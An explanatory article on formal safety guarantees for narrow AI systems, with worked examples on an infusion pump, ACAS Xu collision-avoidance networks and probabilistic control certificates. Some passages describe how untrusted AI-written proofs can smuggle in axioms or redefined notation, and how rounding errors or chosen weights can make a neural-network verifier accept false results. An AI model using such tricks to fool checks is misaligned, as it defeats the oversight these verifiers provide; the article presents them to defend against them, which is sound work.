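# Narrow AI systems with formal safety guarantees, built with the help of general-purpose models

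## What a formal guarantee about a narrow system consists of

A narrow system does one bounded task with known inputs and outputs, such as steering an aircraft away from a collision or decompressing a file. It may consist of ordinary code, a neural network or both. Engineers usually judge such a system by testing it, but for some systems they can also prove mathematically that the system meets a precise written requirement, as long as its surroundings behave as described. Computer scientists call this formal verification. For decades they used it mostly for small, critical pieces of software, because the proofs took experts years to write. General-purpose models, the large AI models that people use for many different tasks, can now write many of these proofs, as well as the programs. This makes verification cheaper and raises the question of which parts of a guarantee people can leave to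 a model they do not trust.

### A pump that must not overdose

Consider a pump that feeds a painkiller into a patient's vein and must never deliver more than 10 mL in any hour. Split time into minutes, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and write d(t) for the amount in mL that reaches the patient in minute t. Three assumptions describe the surroundings:

1. Before minute 1 the patient has received nothing, so d(t) = 0 for every t up to 0.
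2. When the controller commands an amount u(t) of zero or more, the motor delivers at least zero and at most u(t).
3. A flow sensor reports each minute's delivery exactly: m(t) = d(t).

The requirement takes some care. An hour that starts in the middle of a minute touches 61 of the numbered minutes, so a limit on every run of 60 is too weak. The pump could deliver 10 mL at the end of minute 1 and another 10 mL at the start of minute 61, and the patient would get 20 mL within the hour. The requirement therefore has to bound every run of 61 minutes:

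d(t−60) + … + d(t) ≤ 10, for every t.

At the start of minute t the controller adds up the sensor's reports for the previous 60 minutes, R(t) = m(t−60) + … + m(t−1). A nurse's programme or the patient's button requests an amount r(t), zero or more. The controller then commands the request or the remaining allowance, whichever is smaller:

u(t) = min( r(t), 10 − R(t) ).

If the patient has had 9.4 mL in the previous 60 minutes and presses the button for 1 mL, the pump delivers 0.6 mL.

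The proof uses induction to show that the limit holds at the start and that if it holds at one minute, it holds at the next. At t = 0, every term of the sum is zero. Suppose the 61 minutes ending at t−1 contain at most 10 mL. No minute's delivery is negative, so the last 60 of those minutes also contain at most 10 mL, and since the sensor is exact, R(t) ≤ 10. The allowance 10 − R(t) is therefore at least zero, so the pump can stay within it even though the motor cannot withdraw the drug. By the control rule and the second assumption, d(t) ≤ 10 − R(t). Adding R(t) to both sides shows that the 61 minutes ending at t contain at most 10 mL, so the limit holds however long the pump runs.

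The three assumptions form a world model, a mathematical description of the surroundings in which a system acts. The inequality is the specification, a precise statement of what the system must or must not do. A verifier is a procedure that establishes whether the system meets its specification relative to the world model. Here, a careful reader or a program could carry it out by going through the argument line by line. These three terms follow *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024). The proof is a certificate, an object that may be hard to find but that a machine can check.

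### How the patient can come to harm anyway

If the control rule is replaced with u(t) = 0, the pump never delivers anything and the theorem is still true, but the patient is in pain all night, because the specification sets no minimum dose. *Automatic Instantiation of Assurance Cases from Patterns Using Large Language Models* (2024) lists both underinfusion and overinfusion among the hazards of such pumps. Real requirements do include a minimum rate. *Early Validation of High-level System Requirements* (Vašíček, Arias and colleagues, 2024) analyses an open pump specification in which a pump that refuses a dose at the limit drops to a "keep vein open" rate, a trickle that stops the needle from clotting. The toy rule above would fail that requirement because it can cut the flow to zero. The *Singapore Consensus* (2025), a research agenda from an international conference on AI safety, separates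 verification ("did I build the system right?") from validation ("did I build the right system?"), and the pump that delivers nothing passes only verification.

The world model can also be false. Suppose the sensor reads half the true flow while the requests stay high. In minute 1 the pump gives 10 mL and the sensor reports 5. The controller computes a remaining allowance of 5 mL and delivers it, then 2.5, then 1.25. After four minutes the patient has had 18.75 mL. The proof is still valid, but its third assumption does not hold for this pump, so the theorem does not apply. *Safe Environmental Envelopes of Discrete Systems* (2023) gives a more realistic example, a pump that must not give medicine after a power failure. The model of the pump meets this requirement as long as the nurse plugs the pump in first and nobody unplugs it until the treatment ends. If someone unplugs it partway through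 the treatment and the battery runs out, the guarantee no longer holds.

The checker may also have an error. A programmer might forget to apply the cap to small requests, and a faulty checker might accept a "proof" that the limit still holds. Lean (2026), the project behind a widely used proof checker, fixed an error in July 2026 that could let the checker accept any statement as proved.

The trusted base is everything that must be right for the guarantee to hold but that the proof does not establish. For the pump, it includes the three assumptions, the match between the inequality and what the doctor wants, the checker, the compiler that turns the control rule into machine code, and the chip that runs it. Engineers can shrink the trusted base, for instance by using a compiler that has been proved correct, but they cannot eliminate it.

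### Proof and testing

A tester would run the pump on many sequences of requests and measure the output. Even if each request must be a multiple of 0.1 mL between 0 and 10 mL, one hour allows more than 10^120 sequences, so testing can cover only a tiny fraction of them. The proof covers them all because it assumes only that r(t) is not negative, so it holds whether the requests come from a nurse, a neural network or a saboteur.

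The pump that Vašíček and colleagues studied shows how easily a sample can miss. Its specification told the pump to refuse any extra dose that would break the limit. They set the limit at two and a half extra doses in four hours and placed requests at minutes 300, 340 and 380. Their model of the pump refused the third request, and no overdose occurred. Then they moved the requests to minutes 100, 140 and 180, and the patient got too much. Early in the treatment, the four-hour window still reached back to the time before the pump started, when the flow was zero. As the window moved on, the steady background flow took the place of those empty minutes, and no requirement capped the background flow. The specification's authors confirmed that they had left the cap out by mistake. A tester, Vašíček and colleagues remark, would have had to be "lucky" to choose times that exposed it. (The toy pump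 escapes this problem because its rule caps the whole flow, every minute.)

De Moura (2026) argues in *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?* that testing gives confidence, while proof gives a guarantee, because a program can overfit to any fixed set of tests but a proof "cannot be gamed". This is right in that a proof covers every input the specification allows, but a program can still game the specification itself, as the idle pump shows.

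Testing also has the advantage that it can use the real device. A nurse with a measuring cylinder would expose the faulty sensor within minutes, while a proof that assumes an exact sensor would never reveal the fault. Kim, Ayoub and colleagues (2011), in *Safety-Assured Development of the GPCA Infusion Pump Software*, used both methods. They started from the US Food and Drug Administration's reference model of a pain-relief pump, whose control charts have more than 50 states and 100 transitions. They translated it by hand into the language of UPPAAL, a model checker, which searches a model's possible behaviours for violations. After checking the safety requirements, they generated C code from the model, ran it on a real pump and compared its behaviour with the model's.

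Some requirements did not fit the method. One required the power-on self-test to finish within a set time, but the model had no detail about how long the test takes. Kim and colleagues instead interpreted the requirement to mean that the pump must enter an alarm state if the test overruns. This interpretation is sensible, but it is a weaker property than the original requirement.

### Finding a proof and checking one

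Finding proofs has taken a great deal of work. The operating-system kernel seL4 had 8,700 lines of C code as of 2009, and according to Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, proving it correct took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. Checking a proof is far easier. A formal proof is a series of steps, each of which must follow from earlier ones by one of a few fixed rules, so a checker can go through them mechanically. Dalrymple and colleagues say a few hundred lines of code are enough for a checker, and they compare the search for a proof to looking for a needle in a haystack. Whoever searches has to choose among many possible next steps, most of which lead nowhere. In the pump example, the important choice was to carry the bound on the preceding 61 minutes from one minute to the next, and the rest is arithmetic. In larger systems, knowing that the property of interest holds at one step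 is often not enough to prove that it holds at the next, so someone has to discover a stronger property for which it is.

A proof assistant, such as Lean or Rocq, is software in which people or programs write proofs and a small core, the kernel, checks every step. Small search programs called tactics help fill in the steps. Lean's kernel checks the result of each tactic as an ordinary proof, so a bug in a tactic does not make a false theorem pass. Programmers outside the project have written other kernels in different programming languages. The reason, according to a 2026 presentation by the Lean project, is that a disagreement between two independent kernels exposes a bug that neither would catch alone.

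An automatic solver takes a formula from the engineer and searches for values that violate it. It either finds some, proves that none exist, or gives up. For the pump's induction step, the engineer would ask whether any numbers R and d satisfy R ≤ 10, 0 ≤ d ≤ 10 − R and R + d > 10. None do. If the engineer forgets the condition d ≤ 10 − R, the solver can return R = 9 and d = 2 as a counterexample, which is a concrete situation in which the system breaks its specification.

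Unless the solver also writes out a proof for a separate checker, all of its search code becomes part of the trusted base, and that code can have bugs. TBTL's *A Soundness Bug in cvc5's Finite Field Split Solver* documents one in a popular solver. De Moura, who created both the solver Z3 and the proof assistant Lean, argues that AI models should work with proof assistants. He says that a push-button solver that answers only pass or fail gives a model nothing to learn from, and that proofs that depend on a solver often break after a software update or a harmless rewording of the specification. The objection about feedback seems overstated for solvers that return counterexamples, but the one about fragility is harder to answer.

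### Verifying code, a network or a whole control loop

People use "verified" to mean different things. An engineer might verify only the pump's ordinary code and prove, for example, that the function that computes u(t) never returns a negative number when R(t) is at most 10. For this kind of proof, the world model needs to describe only what the programming language means and which inputs the code may receive. *Verifying User Interfaces using SPARK Ada* (2025) covers this kind of work on the T34, a real syringe pump, focusing on its user interface.

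Suppose a neural network reads the patient's heart rate and blood oxygen and proposes the request r(t). A verifier might prove that the network proposes at most 1 mL for every reading within stated ranges. This guarantee covers far more inputs than anyone could test. But it applies only to the network, so it does not rule out a dose of 60 mL in an hour.

An hourly bound requires a proof about the controller together with its surroundings, which the induction provided. Dalrymple and colleagues likewise point out that without a world model, a verifier can only relate a system's inputs to its outputs, whereas people often care about outcomes. The proof holds for any request, so once the capping rule stands between the network and the motor, nobody needs to verify the network to secure the 10 mL limit. The proof does not show whether the network proposes good doses.

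Even the induction proof does not cover what the drug does in the patient's body. Pajic, Mangharam and colleagues (2014), in *Model-driven safety analysis of closed-loop medical systems*, extended the world model to include it. In the system that mLab's *physiological control systems* describes, a supervisor program receives heart rate and blood oxygen readings and can stop the pump. A patient model converts the drug rate into a drug level, which in turn changes those readings. A detailed patient model was too complex to search exhaustively, so Pajic and colleagues analysed it by simulation and ran a model checker on a simpler one. They then had to show that the simpler model preserved the timing that the safety argument relied on.

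### Four jobs for a general-purpose model

A general-purpose model can help to produce a guarantee in four ways. It can do the modelling, which for the pump means writing the three assumptions. It can write the specification by turning "never more than 10 mL in any hour" into an inequality. It can build the system by writing the control rule or the code, and it can prove that the system meets the specification. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss AI help with all four. The talk *Provably Safe AI* proposes a narrower division of labour called "vericoding", in which a person writes the specification, the AI returns a program with a proof, and the person runs a small proof checker.

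An untrusted model can safely write a proof because a checker verifies it. Necula and Lee described this approach, called proof-carrying code, in their 1996 paper *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*. An operating system publishes a safety policy, and a supplier submits a program with a proof that it obeys the policy. The operating system checks the proof before running the program, so it doesn't need to know who the supplier is. Kleppmann applies the same reasoning to language models, noting that if a model invents a step, the checker rejects the proof and the model has to try again. An untrusted model can also write the program itself, provided that the proof is about the same code that later runs.

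The user still has to check the proof carefully. Lean's developers put unreviewed AI-written proofs in the same category as malicious ones. A hostile file might redefine notation so that a trivial theorem looks like the intended one, add an axiom that assumes the answer, or tamper with the computer while it builds the proof. The developers therefore advise users to write the theorem's statement in a separate, trusted file. A tool called comparator then builds the submitted proof in an isolated environment, confirms that its statement matches the trusted one exactly, and rejects any axiom that the user has not allowed.

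Proof checking does not catch errors in modelling or specification. Suppose a general-purpose model writes the pump's specification with runs of 60 minutes instead of 61, and builds the controller to match. The theorem is true and every kernel accepts the proof, yet the pump can deliver 20 mL in an hour. If the model describes a sensor as exact when it reads low, the checker cannot detect the error, because it has no access to the sensor. Lean's developers write that it can establish that someone has proved a statement, "but not whether it is the intended statement".

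Software can catch some of these mistakes. *Towards Realizability Checking of Contracts using Theories* (2015) describes a tool that checks whether any program could meet a given set of requirements. Applied to the six components of a pain-relief pump's controller, the tool found that the requirements for five were achievable and exposed a subtly incorrect requirement in the sixth. But such a check can't catch a requirement that is missing or too weak, since that only makes the system easier to build. Kleppmann expects the main difficulty of verification to move to the specification as proofs become easier to produce. He counts this as progress because a specification is much quicker to write than a proof, though reading and writing specifications still takes expertise.

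## Aircraft collision avoidance with a verified neural network

Unlike the pump's control rule, which fits on one line, the logic that keeps two aircraft apart filled hundreds of gigabytes in its original form. Engineers have tried to replace it with small neural networks whose weights people can't interpret. No general-purpose model helped design these networks or first verify them, so the case also shows how much of the work people had to do themselves.

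### From a decision process to 45 networks

All large commercial aircraft carry TCAS, a system from the 1970s that warns pilots of nearby aircraft and tells them how to avoid a collision. The US Federal Aviation Administration has been developing a family of successors called ACAS X. ACAS Xa, for crewed aircraft, advises pilots to climb or descend, while ACAS Xu, for unmanned aircraft, can also advise turns.

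*Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) describes how the designers modeled an encounter as a Markov decision process instead of writing rules for each kind of encounter. The model specifies how likely each action is to lead from one situation to another and the penalty for each outcome. Collisions carry a large penalty and disruptive alerts a smaller one. Dynamic programming then scores every action in every situation by working backwards from the outcomes.

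ACAS Xu chooses turn advisories using seven variables: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), the angle at which it appears, its heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. It can give five advisories: "clear of conflict", or a weak (1.5 degrees per second) or strong (3 degrees per second) turn to the left or right. A grid over the seven variables has 120 million points, and the table scores every advisory at each point, so it holds 600 million scores. It takes up more than 2 GB, even after engineers thinned it by a factor of 180. Older certified avionics cannot hold that much, and certifying new hardware is slow and expensive.

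Julian and colleagues trained a neural network to reproduce the table. A single network with about 600,000 parameters took up only 2.4 MB, but computing an advisory took 50 times as long as looking it up. They therefore divided the job among 45 networks, one for each combination of nine values of the time until loss of vertical separation and five previous advisories. Each network takes the other five variables as inputs, passes them through six hidden layers and returns five scores. Julian and colleagues report 45 units per hidden layer, or 270 in all, but the networks that other researchers have since analysed each have 300 hidden units and about 13,000 parameters.

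Getting the network to copy the table took a good deal of human diagnosis. Training on ordinary squared error brought the scores close to the table's, but the network gave the same turning advice as the table in only 72–74% of cases, because the best and second-best scores are often nearly equal. Julian and colleagues then penalised errors more heavily when they could change the best advisory, which raised the figure to 90–94%. The first set of 45 small networks still led to near mid-air collisions in 1.85 of every 10,000 simulated encounters, against 1.47 for the table. One cause was a penalty in the table that abruptly lowers the score of "clear of conflict" when an alert is active and the aircraft are on course to pass within 4,000 feet of each other. Small networks represent such jumps badly, so the team removed the penalty from the training data and applied it afterwards with a formula.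 After one more correction to the training, the rate over 10 million encounters was 1.45 in 10,000, almost the same as the table's. Julian and colleagues point out, however, that simulations cannot guarantee that a network behaves correctly in every possible state.

### Splitting a network into cases

Each hidden unit in these networks is a rectified linear unit, or ReLU. It computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs that sum if it is positive (the unit is on) or zero otherwise (the unit is off). If every unit were fixed as on or off, the network would reduce to a linear formula, and linear programming, a fast standard method, could determine whether any input violates the specification. But 300 units have 2^300 on-off combinations, or about 2 × 10^90, so a verifier has to rule out nearly all of them without checking each one individually.

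A network with two hidden units is enough to show how. Let the input x lie between −1 and 1, and let

h₁ = max(0, x), h₂ = max(0, −x), y = h₁ + h₂.

The specification is y ≤ 1.5. The verifier begins with bounds. Each hidden unit outputs something between 0 and 1, so y is at most 2, which is not good enough. It then splits on h₁:

- If h₁ is on, x is at least 0. The sum entering h₂ is −x, which cannot be positive, so h₂ must be off and the verifier need not split on it. The output is y = x, which is at most 1.
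- If h₁ is off, x is at most 0. Then h₁ = 0 and y = −x, which is again at most 1.

The specification holds, and the verifier checked two cases instead of four. If the specification had been y ≤ 0.8, the case with h₁ on would have given a counterexample such as x = 0.9, which anyone can confirm by running the network.

Better bounds can make this split unnecessary. The estimate of 2 was loose because it allowed both units to reach 1 at once, although one needs x = 1 and the other x = −1. A verifier can instead bound each unit by a straight line in x. For x between −1 and 1, h₁ never exceeds (1 + x)/2, and h₂ never exceeds (1 − x)/2. The x cancels in the sum, so y ≤ 1 without any split. In deep networks these lines lose some accuracy at every layer, so verifiers combine them with splitting. In this method, called branch and bound, they compute bounds, split where the bounds are too loose, and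 compute tighter bounds for each part.

No method is likely to be fast on every network. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, proved that the problem is NP-complete. Checking a proposed violation is easy, but finding one can be as hard as a logic puzzle in which someone must choose true or false for each variable so that every clause holds. A network can encode such a puzzle. With 1 for true and 0 for false, the clause "p or q or r" becomes

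1 − max(0, 1 − (p + q + r)),

which equals 1 if at least one of the three is true and 0 if none is. The network adds up its clauses, and asking whether the sum can reach the number of clauses amounts to asking whether the puzzle has a solution. (A few extra units keep the inputs close to 0 or 1.) A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore be fast on every such puzzle, which few computer scientists think possible. This is a statement about the worst case, and real networks can be much easier.

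### The first proofs about ACAS Xu

Before 2017, verifiers that covered more than tiny input regions could handle networks with perhaps 20 hidden units. Reluplex, the algorithm of Katz and colleagues, extends the simplex method for linear programming. It represents a unit's input and output as separate variables and lets them temporarily violate the unit's activation function. It repairs these violations one at a time, and splits a unit into its on and off cases only after repairing it five times. Once it had split about 10% of the units, the bounds on the variables often determined whether each remaining unit was on or off.

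Katz and colleagues first compared Reluplex with five existing solvers on eight simple questions about two of the ACAS Xu networks. With four hours per question, none of the existing solvers answered more than three. Reluplex answered all eight, each in 93 seconds or less. They then wrote ten properties that the networks ought to have:

| | Situation and required output | Networks | Result | Hours |
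|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Intruder distant and much slower: score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer for 4 | 110 |
| 2 | Same situation: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | Counterexamples for 35, proved for 1 | 23 |
| 3 | Intruder straight ahead and approaching: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved | 7.8 |
| 4 | Intruder straight ahead, moving away but slower: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved | 3.5 |
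| 5 | Intruder near, approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | Proved | 5.4 |
| 6 | Intruder far enough away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | Proved | 50 |
| 7 | Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | No answer | – |
| 8 | Large vertical separation after "weak left": "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Counterexample | 11 |
| 9 | Intruder near after "weak right": "strong left" | 1 | Proved | 28 |
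| 10 | Intruder far away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | Proved | 5.5 |

People had to interpret the counterexamples, because a solver can only show that a network and a specification disagree. For property 8, Reluplex found an input on which the network disagreed with the lookup table. Simulations had already shown signs of this discrepancy, and the developers planned to retrain the network. For property 2, Katz and colleagues decided that the networks were fine. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory, so "clear of conflict" can get the worst score even when the intruder is far away. The specification had been too strict, and recognising that required knowledge of the system.

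Reluplex can also check whether small changes to the inputs alter the advisory. For one of five test points, it found that changing each input by at most 0.05 could alter the advisory, and proved that changing each by at most 0.025 could not. Checking this property, called local robustness, requires no knowledge of aircraft. A proof of robustness shows that the advisory is stable around that point, but the advisory could still be wrong.

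### How far the verifiers have come

Researchers now compare their verifiers in an annual competition, VNN-COMP. Eleven teams entered 13 tools in 2026, up from eight teams in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The tests still include the ten ACAS Xu properties, with the first four applied to all 45 networks, which makes 186 test cases. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three tools solved all 186 within the limit of 116 seconds per case, with 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples. These cases include property 7, on which Reluplex had run out of time. One of the three tools, PyRAT, proved property 1 for each of the 45 networks in less than three seconds, not counting its start-up time. Faster hardware explains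 some of the improvement from 110 hours, but hardly all of it.

Size alone is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The largest network in the 2026 competition, the image classifier VGG-16, has 138 million parameters, about ten thousand times as many as an ACAS Xu network, yet the overall winner, α,β-CROWN, proved all 18 properties tested on it. The same tool settled only 38 of 60 questions about much smaller image classifiers, though the questions were chosen to include hard cases. No tool proved any of the 45 properties tested on three networks that recognise traffic signs and have weights restricted mostly to +1 and −1, though α,β-CROWN found 36 counterexamples.

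The properties of the image classifiers are also much weaker. For VGG-16, each property covers a single photograph and requires that the label stay the same when some or all of the pixels change slightly. An ACAS Xu network takes distances, angles and speeds as inputs, so an engineer can write "the intruder is straight ahead" as a range of numbers. Nobody knows how to write "there is an aircraft in this picture" as a condition on 150,528 pixel values. For networks that process images, the difficulty of specifying properties may therefore limit guarantees more than the capacity of the solver does.

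Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University created the runner-up, Vibecheck, in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. It settled 3,108 of the 3,373 questions in the main track, against 3,164 for the winner, α,β-CROWN, and unlike the winner it received no penalty for a wrong answer. Having a general-purpose model write the verifier is riskier than having it write a proof. The competition does not yet require proofs that a separate checker could examine, so a bug anywhere in Vibecheck's code could undermine its guarantees.

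The competition provides some evidence about such bugs, because a counterexample from one tool exposes a false "proved" from another. It also includes puzzles with answers known in advance and networks with deliberately hidden counterexamples. But the designers of one test, a set of 200 questions about small vision transformers, warn that it may not reveal an unsound verifier, because they removed the questions with easily found counterexamples. On that test, a tool called ACT, which came tenth overall, answered "proved" to every question, while α,β-CROWN did so for 123. ACT may simply be good at transformers, or some of its answers may be wrong. The organisers eventually want to require a proof with every "proved", and once they do, it will matter much less who or what wrote the verifier.

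### Rounding

These proofs usually treat a network as a function on real numbers, but a computer rounds its results at almost every step. In single precision, a common number format for neural networks, the next number after 100,000,000 is 100,000,008. Calculating 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 from left to right therefore gives 0, while subtracting the large numbers first gives 1. Because of such rounding, the same network can give slightly different outputs on different chips or with different software, and these may all differ from the output of the function in the proof.

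Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, turned this into an attack on image classifiers. They used MIPVerify, a verifier that is supposed either to prove robustness or to return a counterexample. The attack has three steps:

1. Dim an image until MIPVerify only just reports that no small change to it can alter the label. A further dimming by less than one part in ten million would change the verdict.
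2. Use MIPVerify to find the permitted change that brings the network closest to a different label.
3. Make random changes of about two ten-millionths to the pixels of the resulting image until rounding errors tip the network over.

The final image is within the permitted range but gets a different label, although the verifier had ruled this out. Jia and Rinard found such images for all five methods they tried for running a network, on ordinary processors and on graphics chips. They also showed that someone who can choose the network's weights can make another verifier, CROWN, return wrong results. This second attack is the more worrying one if a buyer relies on a verifier to decide whether to accept a network from an untrusted supplier, human or AI.

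The danger seems smaller for ACAS Xu. An attacker has to tune the image until it is extremely close to the boundary, and chance encounters between aircraft will rarely come so close to one. Still, the proofs from 2017 have this gap. Reluplex measured its accumulated rounding error after every 5,000 basic steps and reset its equations if the error exceeded one millionth. Katz and colleagues write that this increases confidence but does not guarantee correct answers.

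Jia and Rinard see two real remedies. A verifier can calculate with ranges wide enough to contain every possible rounding error, both its own and the network's. PyRAT's developers say their tool is sound in this sense on ordinary processors, but they do not extend the claim to the graphics chips it uses for larger problems. Engineers can instead use networks that calculate with whole numbers of limited size, which removes floating-point rounding. A machine-checked proof is only a partial remedy, because it would expose errors the verifier made during its search but, if the theorem is about real numbers, would not cover rounding in the deployed network.

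Rounding also affects counterexamples. Earlier editions of the competition accepted counterexamples that broke the rules by a small amount, so one tool could correctly prove a property while another received credit for refuting it. Since 2026, the input must satisfy the specification exactly, and the organisers run the network in one fixed software environment. If the output violates the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the result no longer counts against a tool that returned "proved". Ladner and colleagues call the rule a compromise, since the fixed environment also rounds.

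### When the network is right and the aircraft still collide

Property 3 covers an intruder 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, almost straight ahead and flying towards the other aircraft. The two speeds are at least 980 and 960 feet per second, so the gap closes by at least 1,940 feet every second. If the aircraft are exactly head-on and at the same height, they meet in less than a second. Even a strong turn moves the aircraft only about 20 feet sideways in that time, so they would still collide even though all 42 networks provably avoid "clear of conflict" here.

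The property is still worth proving, since a network that violated it would be badly broken. But it concerns only a single output. Whether the encounter is safe depends on the earlier advisories and on how both aircraft responded to them, so proving it safe requires a world model.

Suppose an advisory tells a pilot in level flight to climb at 25 feet per second, the intruder is flying level at the same height, and the aircraft must be at least 100 feet apart vertically when they pass. If the pilot climbs at once, the advisory can come as late as four seconds before they pass. If the pilot takes five seconds to react, it must come at least nine seconds before. If the intruder climbs at the same rate, no amount of warning is enough. Each advisory is thus safe in a region of situations that depends on assumptions about both pilots.

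Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues worked out such regions for ACAS X and proved them correct in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for the Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*. A hybrid system combines continuous changes, such as those in an aircraft's position, with changes at distinct moments, such as a new advisory. The theorem gives the conditions under which an advisory is safe, regardless of how it was produced, so it can be used to check the real tables. Jeannin and colleagues did this and found situations in which the table's advisory conflicted with the theorem. Each conflict gives the developers a specific situation to examine, which a simulated collision rate would not.

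Their follow-up, *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (2016), extends the proofs to cases in which the system issues further advisories. *Formally Verified Next-generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, 2022) removes some of the assumptions about the intruder by modeling the encounter as a game, so the proof has to provide a good response to whatever the other player does. None of these proofs covers the ACAS Xu networks, although Katz and colleagues had suggested combining the two kinds of analysis.

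*Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022) describes an attempt to prove the networks safe in the full loop, where each advisory changes the aircraft's path and the new positions become the next inputs. The paper introduces a method that first rounds the inputs to a grid, so that each cell has a single advisory, in effect turning the network back into a lookup table. The analysis then works backwards from collisions, repeatedly calculating which situations could have led to one a moment earlier, given the advisories. If it reaches a valid starting situation, it has found a counterexample. If it runs out of earlier situations first, the system is safe.

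The method could handle all valid starting positions and speeds, but it found many near mid-air collisions instead of proving the system safe. These near-collisions occurred even with ideal sensors and manoeuvres, and they also occurred in the original system without the grid. Julian and colleagues had seen near-collisions in simulations with sensor noise, and the new result shows that noise was not the only cause. Some of the counterexamples involved more extreme speeds than those found by random simulation. The method did prove safety in more limited scenarios, but only for the version with the grid.

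The networks had satisfied most of the ten properties, but those properties constrain only one advisory at a time, and a series of individually reasonable advisories can still lead to a collision. Working backwards through a grid of situations can find such a series for a network of any size, but the number of cells multiplies with each variable that describes the situation. With many variables, engineers need a more compact argument, such as a certificate that covers the controller and its surroundings together.

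## Learned controllers with certificates and backup controllers

The backward search through the ACAS Xu encounters had to check a grid of situations. A certificate for a whole control loop replaces the grid with one function that assigns a number to every state of the system, such as a position and a speed. If that number changes in the right way at every state, the system behaves well along every path, without anyone having to compute the paths. Checking such a function means checking that a few inequalities hold.

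### Three kinds of certificate

A Lyapunov function, after the Russian mathematician who introduced the idea in 1892, behaves like the stored energy of a system with friction. Suppose a system should settle at a rest point, labelled 0. A Lyapunov function V must satisfy three conditions:

- V(0) = 0.
- V(x) > 0 at every other state x.
- V falls over time at every state other than 0, so dV/dt < 0. If the system moves in steps, V must be lower at the next state than at the current one.

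A system that starts close enough to the rest point then stays near it and eventually settles there. If V merely never rises, the system stays near the point but may not settle.

Often the aim is only to keep the system out of trouble. For this, engineers use a barrier function B, also called a barrier certificate:

- B(x) ≤ 0 at every starting state.
- B(x) > 0 at every unsafe state.
- dB/dt < 0 wherever B(x) = 0.

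To become unsafe, the system would have to cross the boundary B = 0 from below, but B is falling everywhere on that boundary. A system that moves in steps could jump over the boundary, so a common condition for such systems is that B never rises from one step to the next. The bound on the preceding 61 minutes served this purpose for the pump. *Barrier Certificates Revisited* (2013) points out that a system can be safe even if nobody finds a barrier function for it, so a failed search is only weak evidence that the system is unsafe.

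When the disturbances are random, some very unlikely sequence of them may lead to an unsafe state whatever the controller does, so the guarantee has to be a probability. The certificate is then a supermartingale, a quantity whose expected next value is never higher than its current value. It must also be zero or more everywhere and at least 1 at every unsafe state. The chance of ever reaching an unsafe state is then at most the certificate's starting value. For the same reason, a gambler who brings one cent to a fair or unfavourable game, and cannot go into debt, has at most a 1% chance of ever holding a dollar.

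### A worked example with noise

Let x be a machine's deviation from its target. At each step the controller halves the deviation and a random disturbance w is added:

x′ = 0.5x + w.

Whatever has happened before, w has mean 0 and variance 0.01. The machine starts with x between −0.5 and 0.5 and is unsafe when |x| is at least 5. The candidate function V(x) = x²/25 is at least 1 at every unsafe state and at most 0.25/25 = 0.01 at the start.

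The average of (0.5x + w)² is 0.25x² + 0.01, because the term that contains both x and w averages to zero. Dividing by 25 gives

expected V(x′) = 0.25 V(x) + 0.0004.

So V usually falls, but very close to x = 0 the noise pushes it up by at most 0.0004 a step. V is therefore not quite a supermartingale, and the bound depends on how long the machine runs. Over 100 steps the noise can add at most 0.04. If we end each run after 100 steps, or as soon as the machine becomes unsafe, the average final value of V is at most 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. V is at least 1 at the end of every run that became unsafe, so at most 5% of runs can become unsafe within 100 steps.

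If the true variance is 0.04 instead of 0.01, V can rise by 0.0016 a step and the bound becomes 0.01 + 0.16 = 17%. The proof of the 5% bound is correct, but it applies to a machine with a variance of 0.01.

The proof assumes only a mean and a variance for w, and under those assumptions the 4% bound for a machine that starts at x = 0 is almost as tight as possible. Suppose w is almost always exactly 0, but one time in 2,500 it is +5 or −5. Its variance is 25/2,500 = 0.01, as required. The machine becomes unsafe at the first jump, which happens within 100 steps with probability 3.9%. If w instead follows a bell curve, x rarely goes beyond 0.35, and the chance that it reaches 5 is negligible. A better guarantee therefore needs a world model that describes w in more detail.

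*Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees* (Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues, 2023) uses a certificate for tasks where a system must reach a target without becoming unsafe on the way. The certificate's expected value must fall by at least a fixed amount at each step until the system arrives. In the example, V falls by at least 0.0008 on average whenever |x| is at least 0.2. The machine therefore has at least a 99% probability of coming within 0.2 of zero without becoming unsafe first, however long that takes. This second guarantee no longer applies after the machine arrives.

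### Training against counterexamples

For a linear system, engineers can compute a Lyapunov function with standard methods. No general method exists for nonlinear systems, so people used to guess a form, such as a polynomial of degree four, and solve for its coefficients. Abate, Ahmed and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Synthesis of Lyapunov Neural Networks*, trained a small neural network to be the function instead. Their loop works as follows:

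1. A learner picks random states and trains the network until the Lyapunov conditions hold at all of them.
2. A verifier, the solver Z3, searches the whole region for a state that violates a condition.
3. If Z3 finds one, the learner adds it to the training states, together with 20 random points nearby, and trains again. If Z3 proves that none exists, the conditions hold throughout the region.

They demonstrate the loop on a system with two variables,

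dx/dt = −x + xy, dy/dt = −y,

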